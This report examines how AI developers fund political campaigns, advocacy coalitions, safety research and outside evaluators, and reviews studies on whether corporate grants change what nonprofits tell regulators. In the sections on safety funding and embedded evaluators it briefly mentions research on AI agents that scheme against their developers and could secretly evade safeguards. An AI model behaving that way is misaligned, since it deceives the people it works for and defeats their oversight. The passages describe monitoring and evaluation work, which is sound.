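Other advocates thought OpenAI had gained too much. In March 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, joined child-safety organizations in asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. EPIC (2026) argued that the initiative's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies shouldn't write the rules for harms they cause.

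### A coalition whose supporters didn't know who paid

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was also part of the campaign for the act. It asked child-safety and advocacy organizations for support, and some of the people involved were surprised to learn that OpenAI was funding the coalition, according to a San Francisco Standard report that Gizmodo summarized. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cited The Wall Street Journal for OpenAI's $10 million pledge to advance the act, and also reported that OpenAI supplied all of the coalition's money and that the outreach didn't mention this.

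OpenAI publicly supported the measure, as anyone who followed the January announcement knew. But a parents' group that received a request from a coalition of child-safety advocates would reasonably want to know whether the coalition was independent of the company. Supporters who didn't know who funded the coalition couldn't judge whether OpenAI could shut it down for seeking stronger rules.

Both outlets called the act a bill, which suggests that its backers had switched from a ballot measure to legislation. It is unclear whether the bill reached a final vote.

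Common Sense Media should be judged differently from the coalition. It used a bill and a threatened ballot measure against OpenAI before it compromised, so it was able and willing to oppose the company. Unlike the AFT, it has no members who elect its leaders, so parents who disliked the compromise couldn't vote it down. OpenAI pledged $10 million to advance the act, not as a grant to Common Sense itself.

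The coalition was campaigning for OpenAI's own measure, and all of its reported income came from OpenAI. Some of its supporters certainly cared about children's safety, and the measure might have protected children, but the coalition wasn't representing parents against the company.

At least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations by the time EPIC asked the company to withdraw the measure. The families don't need OpenAI's permission or money to take it to court. If EPIC was right that the measure would have made such lawsuits harder, OpenAI was funding a campaign in parents' name for a law that would have weakened parents' best means of holding it responsible.

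## Developer money in AI-policy campaigns and safety organizations

OpenAI's child-safety money in California funded a campaign the company agreed with. Much larger sums went into the 2026 congressional elections, where two rival networks fought over how to regulate AI. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants stricter rules, while OpenAI's president and his wife personally gave $25 million to one that wants lighter rules. People who dislike one developer's politics can therefore get support from its wealthy competitor, but neither donor has a reason to fund campaigns against itself.

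### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, had founded the group to counter a better-funded opponent of strict AI rules, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Anthropic said it shared four priorities with the group:

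- Developers of the most powerful models should tell the public more about how they manage risks.
- Congress should pass a strong federal law, and should not block states from regulating AI unless it does.
- The government should restrict exports of AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals.
- New regulation should concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic said that 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but that most of the political money was going to groups that opposed regulation. It also said it was not seeking an advantage for itself, since good regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

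Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said that transparency was no longer enough (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. These rules could cost Anthropic a lot, since a government could use them to delay or block its own models.

Anthropic's money can't be used to influence the election of any candidate, though most people first assumed it could. Bloomberg's story on the February gift, by Birnbaum, was headlined *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. It adds that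 the confusion probably helped Public First Action, because politicians believed a very rich company was ready to pay for its election ads.

A group can follow the restriction and still help a politician. Public First Action said in an ad that New Jersey needed "leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards. Because the ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, it didn't necessarily count as election spending.

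Anthropic's money may also let Public First Action spend more of its other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) can't make electing candidates its primary activity, which lawyers have typically taken to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. On that reading, a group that spends $40 million on public education can spend almost $40 million on candidates. Transformer cautioned that the real limit for Public First Action might be much lower. The group also works with three super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

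### Leading the Future

The better-funded opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants one national standard instead of state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Reuters counted another $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) had put the money tied to the firm at $100 million.

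Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue ads without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). In its ads, Build American AI asked Congress to pass a national standard so that states would not write their own.

OpenAI said the Brockmans had given as private citizens. That distinction matters legally, but OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. Brockman also signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety accord for OpenAI in September, while the super PAC he had funded was working to elect opponents of strict regulation.

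The Brockmans later backed out of a second $25 million donation. Greg Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Many OpenAI employees had objected to the super PAC's attacks on a New York candidate who wanted to regulate AI. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI employees tended to side with Anthropic in their own political donations.

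| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Can it pay for election ads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | His own | A pro-regulation super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | Leading the Future | $25 million | Yes |
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | Investors' | Leading the Future | At least $50 million | Yes |

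Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Several Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had also given more than $880,000 directly to candidates, and OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Candidates can spend this money on staff and rallies as well as ads.

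The table is probably incomplete. News reports on Leading the Future's largest donors name Brockman rather than OpenAI, but public filings don't show who paid for Build American AI. Public First Action's side has also received millions of dollars from donors it hasn't named.

### What the campaigns achieved

Public First's network says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. They include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

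Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't mean much, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks concentrated on primaries and stayed out of most general elections. Voters had also turned against the industry by then. Two-thirds said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so some of the pro-regulation candidates might have won without help.

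The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state lawmaker behind New York's AI safety law, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the fight mobilized AI safety advocates and turned OpenAI's employees against Brockman's donations, so the victory may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped.

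Leading the Future also has an easier job. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that a bill to regulate AI needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future can succeed by helping to block bills there, while Public First needs majorities in both chambers and has to avoid a veto.

### Do they speak for the public?

Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First Action, told The New Republic that AI was too important to "let a few billionaires decide" its future. Polls suggest that most Americans agree with him about regulation, but they have no say over what his group asks for. Those who think its proposals are too weak can only decline to donate. Political strategists lead the group, and Anthropic mentions no members in its announcements who could elect or remove them.

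Many of the ads said little about AI. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican backed by Public First, said that President Trump had promised she would "never let you down". Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat backed by Leading the Future's network, for standing up to drug companies. Voters who liked those ads weren't endorsing anyone's AI policy. They may not have known that the industry had paid for the ads, since the super PACs had names such as American Mission.

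The four priorities Anthropic listed for Public First Action also omit data centers' noise, water use and electricity use. Many voters disagree with every large developer about data centers, and forty-three cities voted to restrict them. Carson noticed the voters' anger. After a Republican senator lost in South Carolina, he told Miller and colleagues that "being pro-data center can't help you". A group can reasonably concentrate on catastrophic risks, but residents fighting a data center, especially one that Anthropic would use, would have to look elsewhere for help.

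Unlike most community grantees, Public First Action can do a developer real harm by campaigning for a law or, through its allies, against a politician. It also has other donors. The group and its PACs had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). July's gift brought the total to more than $100 million, so Anthropic's share was at most 40%. The group could probably survive without Anthropic's money, but it would have to cut back a lot.

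Leading the Future, a super PAC, advocates fewer limits on AI companies, and its largest known donors have financial stakes in AI. Some of the candidates it supports may represent their constituents well, but the super PAC doesn't represent anyone against an AI developer.

### How far rivalry helps

Because AI developers compete with each other, they fund some genuine opposition. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported state laws in California and New York. Supporters of those laws therefore have an ally with tens of millions of dollars. Without the donors on Anthropic's side, Bores would have had far less help against Leading the Future's $8 million.

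Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group, would prefer that none of these super PACs existed. Since the Supreme Court allows them, he told The New Republic, he would rather some of the money supported regulation. That is a sensible position for a campaigner who has to win votes under the current rules.

But the rivalry helps only where the developers disagree. Suppose Congress considered a bill requiring AI companies to pay every author whose books they had used to train a model. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to pay, so neither would have a commercial reason to campaign for it. The same is true of a tax on AI revenue.

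A company can also support strict rules that suit it. Export controls on chips would mainly hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's proposal to let governments block dangerous models would constrain the company more, so it is better evidence that Anthropic means what it says about scrutiny. But Anthropic wrote the proposal and decided how much money to put behind it. If Public First Action began campaigning for something Anthropic opposed, such as a moratorium on new models, the company could stop giving.

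Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, is the clearest case of someone defying a political donor in AI-policy campaigns. The super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting him, and he then came out in favor of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. But Donalds was a candidate rather than a grantee, so the super PAC had not given him a budget that it could later cut.

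The American Federation of Teachers is still the best example of a recipient that campaigned against its funders. Public First Action's reported positions don't show it doing the same. It opposes a federal ban on state AI rules, and so does Amodei, who called one such ban "too blunt".

OpenAI's employees may have influenced Brockman more than any grantee did. They depend on the company for their salaries, but OpenAI would struggle to replace many of them at once, so they are freer to object than most small nonprofits are.

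OpenAI has also asked outsiders to test and challenge ideas, "including ours". More than 400 people and organizations responded. In August 2026 the company, not the Foundation, awarded 14 research and policy projects $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

The Tax Foundation, a research group, will use its award to study how governments should raise revenue if AI shifts income away from wages. It could recommend a tax that OpenAI dislikes. The Abundance Institute will study how states can supply data centers with electricity while giving local people measurable benefits. The projects run for six months and results are due in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether any will contradict the company. Most of the recipients are think tanks and universities, which can publish findings that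 OpenAI doesn't welcome but don't usually organize the people those findings concern.

### Paying for safety research

Developers also fund research into whether AI systems are dangerous. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in October 2023, and it raised more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. OpenAI's nonprofit contributed $1 million in 2024, as reported in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

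The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator". Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four developers, took over the fund. As a result, no outside organization now separates the grants from the companies whose models the grantees study.

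In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against the people they work for. Other recipients planned to study cyberattacks and biological threats. The Forum said it had reviewed the proposals rigorously, but it didn't name the reviewers or say whether the developers could see or delay the results. The rest of the money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

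In February 2026, OpenAI gave up more control over a $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, created the fund and selects the projects, which typically get between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

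OpenAI supplied roughly a fifth of the fund's £27 million. Applicants have to persuade the institute rather than OpenAI, so the fund is among the closest examples of arm's-length funding that a developer has provided voluntarily, though OpenAI can decline to contribute again. The fund supports work in mathematics, economics and computer science, so a tenants' group or a union local would have no reason to apply.

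The OpenAI Foundation's own safety money is much larger and less visible. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, which is more than the People-First AI Fund awarded in two years. The grants would cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He promised to share details soon, but the Foundation did not announce the recipients in its latest headlines in early November.

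Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants the program to support independent institutions that evaluate AI models. Those institutions would presumably need to evaluate OpenAI's models. A grant from his program could pay for excellent research, but an evaluator that relied on it would have to tell its main funder when the funder's company had built something unsafe.

### Evaluators inside the company

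Evaluators can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. To find out whether an unreleased model deceives its makers, they need access to the model, records of its training, and time with the engineers who built it. Only the developer can provide these, and it can withdraw them.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organizations would assess its systems from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

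- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behavior.

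OpenAI offered the outside evaluators source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models, depending on what each assessment needs. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. Those terms matter at least as much as who pays, because an evaluator barred from publishing a damaging result can't warn anyone outside the company.

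Even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish would not represent the people a model affects, because its job is to find out what the model does. Suppose a developer sells a model that handles insurance claims, and METR or Apollo confirms that it follows instructions, hides nothing and makes fewer mistakes than people do. That finding helps customers but not the 300 claims clerks whose employer is about to replace them with the model. The clerks are losing their jobs because the model works, so they need someone who can bargain over layoffs. An evaluator that took their side would lose its credibility as a neutral tester.

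If the tests showed instead that the model wrongly rejected claims from older patients, a lawyer for those patients could use the report in court. Someone would still have to find the patients, hire the lawyer and decide whether to accept a settlement.

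## Does company money change what recipients say?

A nonprofit that has just received money from a company's foundation is more likely to comment on the same proposed federal rules as the company, and its wording is slightly closer to the company's. The evidence covers large US companies up to 2016 and can't show how often the money changed a group's mind rather than going to a group that already agreed. A small one-time grant like OpenAI's probably changes few minds, but the hope of another grant could keep some groups quiet.

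### Where companies give

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, tested whether corporate foundations give more where a member of Congress matters to the company. They followed 324 foundations tied to large US companies from 1998 to 2014.

Companies must report which issues they lobby on, so the researchers could count how many of a company's main issues each House member's committees handled. They checked whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in a member's district when that member joined a relevant committee.

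The researchers compared each foundation's giving to the same district over time. A company's lasting ties to a district don't explain why its giving would rise when the district's representative gains a committee seat. Such ties may be why a bank gives to charities in New York, where its employees live, and why New York's representatives want seats on the financial committee.

A 1% increase in the overlap between a company's issues and a member of Congress's committees was associated with a 0.04% increase in the company's charitable gifts to the member's district and a 0.64% increase in campaign donations from its political action committee. Bertrand and colleagues assumed that all of the campaign money was political. Because charitable giving responded about one-sixteenth as strongly, they estimated that 6.3% of it was political too. That would have been about $1.13 billion in 2014, or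 2.5 times what corporate and other political action committees gave candidates in a year.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a committee seat raises the value of charitable giving and campaign donations to the company by the same proportion. If a seat raised the value of campaign donations twice as much, the share of charitable giving that is political would be 12.6%.

Two other tests supported the same conclusion. Charitable giving to a district fell when its representative left Congress, then recovered as the successor gained seniority. A nonprofit with a member of Congress on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar nonprofit without one, though this may be because members join the boards of well-run charities.

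Bertrand and colleagues measured what companies did but did not examine what charities said. A food bank might never learn that it got a grant partly because its representative sat on a particular committee, and so would have no reason to change its views. The study is therefore evidence that companies sometimes choose recipients for political reasons, but not that recipients support the companies in return.

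Committee seats affected giving most when the recipients worked in education or human services. The researchers found no clear effect on giving to arts, health or environmental charities. Service, youth and education groups made up 63% of OpenAI's first list, but they would be common on almost any list of community grants.

A similar method could test the Effective Altruism Forum complaint about OpenAI spreading money across politicians' districts, by checking whether the districts of legislators who oversee AI received more than their share. But a single round of grants wouldn't show whether giving changed when legislators moved between committees, the evidence that makes the 2020 study persuasive.

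### What grantees tell regulators

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it normally publishes a draft and gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment. Companies and nonprofits both write in, and the agency has to consider what they say. It may give more weight to a nonprofit that agrees with a company if it doesn't know that the company funds the nonprofit.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax records of corporate foundations. In one example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for low-income families. The next year both commented on a proposed mortgage rule. The bank warned that some borrowers wouldn't be able to get a loan, and Greenlining objected that a 20% down payment would keep families from buying homes.

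The researchers didn't accuse either organization of deception. Greenlining had its own obvious reason to oppose large down payments, so it might have written the same letter without the grant. To look for a wider pattern, the researchers asked whether such pairs of comments became more common after a gift.

Nonprofits were more likely to comment on the same rule as a company when that company had recently given them money. On average, a given company and nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule in a given year. If the company had given to the nonprofit that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76%. This compares the same pair in different years, so a long-standing relationship between the two can't explain the increase. After also accounting for years in which either organization was unusually active, the increase was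 46%. In that stricter test, gifts made the year after a comment were not linked to it.

The change in wording was much smaller. The researchers used software that scores two texts as more similar when they share words, especially rare ones. After a recent gift, the similarity between a company's comment and its grantee's was 6.1% of a standard deviation above the pair's usual level. If the scores followed a bell curve, this increase would move an average pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, so chance is a more plausible explanation here than for the first finding.

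The researchers also checked whether donors and grantees were using the same words to argue opposite sides, and found no sign of this. Nor did they find any sign that gifts made the tone of the comments more similar. The second result weakens the case that the money buys agreement, although counting negative words is a crude way to measure a position.

Bertrand and colleagues offered two explanations for the overall pattern. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or a company may give to groups that already share its view on a particular rule so that those groups can afford to speak. The researchers thought the second explanation would require companies to time their gifts very precisely. But they noted that large companies employ specialists who follow federal agencies every day and know which allies to call on, so such timing doesn't seem far-fetched.

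A company's gift can mislead a regulator even if it doesn't change the recipient's views. When a company's recent grantee had also commented on a proposed rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule more closely resembled the company's comment. The regulator may have thought it was hearing from two independent parties.

Most of OpenAI's grantees are unlike the groups in this study. Of about 213,000 organizations that received money from the corporate foundations, only about 5% commented on any federal rule during the period. A youth orchestra or food bank would probably not be among them. The data also end six years before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how AI companies behave.

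### When a grantee does change its position

Bertrand and colleagues also collected cases in which the sequence of events more strongly suggests that company money changed what recipients said. Members of a Cleveland church marched against an electricity company's plan, and their leader expressed concerns about it. The company's foundation gave the church $100,000 in 2016, and that year the leader was the first to sign a letter supporting the plan.

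The Florida branch of the NAACP, the civil-rights organization, received $225,000 from a power company and sent regulators comments copied from the company's lobbying materials. The branch's director later said it was clear that the group had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money.

These cases prove that community groups sometimes change their public positions for a donor. They can't show how often it happens, because journalists and campaigners look for scandals, and a group that quietly ignored its donor's wishes wouldn't make news.

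### Google, New America and Barry Lynn

The best-known case involving a technology company concerns New America, a Washington think tank. It had received $21 million since 1999 from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Schmidt also chaired New America until 2016, according to The Hill's *Google critic fired from think tank funded by company*.

Barry Lynn ran New America's Open Markets program, which argued that Google and other large companies had too much market power. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion, and Lynn posted a statement praising the fine. The statement briefly disappeared from New America's website, according to Fox News' *Google critic reportedly ousted from think tank funded by company* (2017). Schmidt told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was unhappy with the statement.

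A couple of days later, Slaughter told Lynn he had to leave (Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank*, 2017). She wrote that "the time has come for Open Markets and New America to part ways". Nearly ten employees and unpaid fellows would go with him (Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*).

Lynn said New America had pushed him out for criticizing Google. His team told The Intercept (2017) that the emails about his departure "clearly show the influence that Google wields".

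Slaughter denied this from the start, telling Lynn that the decision was "in no way based on the content" of his work, Fortune (2017) reported. When The New York Times published the story in August, she called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the expulsion "absolutely false". In the same statement, New America (2017) said that Open Markets had worked there for more than ten years and that its position was "not news to Google". Farrell writes in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee who criticized* that Schmidt also denied that his displeasure was the reason.

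Slaughter's explanation was that Lynn had repeatedly refused to be open and collegial. Lee's *What Anne Marie Slaughter doesn’t get about scholarly independence* quotes an interview in which she said he had broken "strong implicit norms about providing a heads-up". The Intercept thought the emails didn't show Lynn being dismissive of his colleagues, but it found too little context to say definitively who was right.

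The two accounts overlap. Before an earlier event, Slaughter had told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to think about "how you are imperiling funding for others", according to emails that the blog Progress Pond quoted. She may really have objected to Lynn's manners, but the dispute was also partly about the donor, because at least some of the trouble he caused his colleagues was the risk of losing Google's money.

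New America's explanation also doesn't easily account for the whole team's departure. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* pointed out that an organization with a personnel problem would normally dismiss the person and keep the program. One possible reason is that Lynn had built the team and its members wanted to stay with him. New America's executive vice president called the move a "mutual decision".

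No public evidence shows that Google asked for Lynn's removal, and Google may not have needed to. An organization that wants a larger grant can work out for itself what might annoy the donor. Removing a critic this publicly can also backfire. Twenty-five current and former fellows questioned Google's role in a letter to the board, and one fellow resigned, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank*. Lynn continued his campaign at a new organization, the Open Markets Institute.

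The case is also a partial counterexample, because Open Markets criticized Google from inside an organization that Google funded. New America still took the company's money and did not force Lynn out until 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, which campaigned for a tax on its funders, is a stronger counterexample, but it could rely on dues if needed. Lynn's team had to leave when New America's president decided it should.

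### Four ways the money could matter

A grant can influence public debate even if no recipient changes its mind. The examples here are from Bertrand and colleagues.

| Effect | Example from another industry | How likely with a one-time grant of up to 10% of budget |
|---|---|---|
| The group drops a position | Save the Children stopped campaigning for soda taxes after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo | Unlikely |
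| The group stays silent | Hard to document, because nobody records the letters a group didn't sign | Possible, if the group hopes for more money |
| The group shifts its effort | A homeless shelter funded by AT&T's foundation wrote to regulators in support of a telephone merger | Likely, toward using AI |
| The funder selects mild groups | Mobil's foundation listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most of its 1994 grants | Likely |

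Few People-First grantees had taken a public position on AI companies before they received their grants. Those that had would risk losing their members' trust if they abandoned that position for a modest sum. When the gay-rights group GLAAD endorsed AT&T's proposed purchase of T-Mobile USA and its funding from AT&T became public, its president and six board members resigned.

A group risks much less by staying silent, since its members may never learn that someone invited it to join a campaign. Groups hold back mainly because they hope for another grant, and some companies have stopped funding their critics. Peabody Coal ended its funding for a St. Louis branch of the NAACP after the branch criticized coal to federal regulators. The company reportedly explained, "We only give money to our friends".

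Suppose a legal aid office with a $2 million budget received a $200,000 grant and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of another that size, which is worth $20,000 on average. If signing a letter against OpenAI would halve that chance, signing would cost the office an average of $10,000. An office whose clients were angry about AI would probably sign anyway, but one with only a mild interest might not. If the office had the same chance of getting $1 million from one of the OpenAI Foundation's larger programs, and signing still halved it, the average cost would be $50,000.

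Small grants can therefore make recipients cautious if they think bigger ones may follow. The Foundation's warning not to expect more money should reduce this effect, though grantees could still reapply. A group might also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to grants, such as the subpoenas OpenAI sent its critics.

The fund is partly meant to shift groups' effort. An organizer who spends one day a week testing translation software has one less day for organizing, though the software may save her more time than that. The group could also use the grant for organizing instead, but many of the groups that told the Foundation they wanted to explore AI will presumably explore it.

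The funder can avoid criticism without pressuring anyone by selecting groups that are unlikely to criticize it, and this selection is probably the strongest of the four effects in this program. The eligibility rules kept out many likely opponents, though not PICO. Researchers can't detect this effect by asking whether grantees have changed their views, because a group that never wanted to criticize OpenAI will seem as free to do so after the grant as before it.

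### How to test it on OpenAI's fund

Groups that applied were probably more interested in AI and less hostile to OpenAI from the start, so a simple comparison of grantees with other nonprofits would be misleading. Comparing applicants that barely won with those that barely lost would be better, since the two groups should be similar apart from the money.

About 3,000 groups applied in 2025 and 208 won. If the reviewers ranked the applicants, a study could compare the 150 lowest-ranked winners with the 150 highest-ranked losers. Researchers would collect each group's public statements about AI, including testimony, comments to regulators, lawsuits, open letters and press interviews, from two years before the awards to two years after. People who didn't know which groups had won would then classify the statements.

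Researchers should record grant winners' criticism of OpenAI separately from their criticism of Google or Meta. If winners stopped criticizing OpenAI but kept criticizing its competitors, the grant would be the most likely reason. If they said less about every AI company, they might have become more enthusiastic about the technology or just been busier. A drop in their work on unrelated subjects would suggest that AI was taking up their time.

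The biggest difficulty is how few small charities criticize AI companies at all. Suppose 5% of the near-winners did, which is seven or eight groups out of 150. If the grant halved that rate, about four of 150 winners would speak out, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The study would need roughly 900 groups on each side to reliably detect a drop of that size, but the fund has made only 371 awards in its two open rounds.

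Researchers could get a clearer answer by working with a real campaign that invited all 300 groups to sign the same letter, such as one supporting an AI law OpenAI opposed. If 45 near-winners signed and only 22 winners did, the difference probably wouldn't be due to chance. Researchers could then ask directors in confidential interviews whether they had thought about their next grant application when deciding.

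OpenAI would have to give independent researchers several records:

- the names of all applicants, and which ones were eligible
- the reviewers' scores or rankings
- the list that reviewers sent to the board, with every change the directors made
- the size and date of each grant, and the terms of the grant agreements
- which groups applied again, and what happened to those applications

The researchers could promise to publish only totals, to spare rejected applicants embarrassment. The list sent to the board is especially important because researchers could use it to check whether critics with good scores lost more often than other applicants. If the directors removed groups for criticizing OpenAI, the winners and near-winners would no longer be similar, and a difference caused by selection would look like a change in behavior.

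The near-winners might also be withholding criticism, since a group that barely lost has good reason to apply again. If the fund had made both winners and near-winners quieter, the study would find no difference between them. Researchers would therefore also need to compare them with groups that had similar budgets and causes but had never applied. That comparison would be less precise, because groups that don't apply may already dislike OpenAI.
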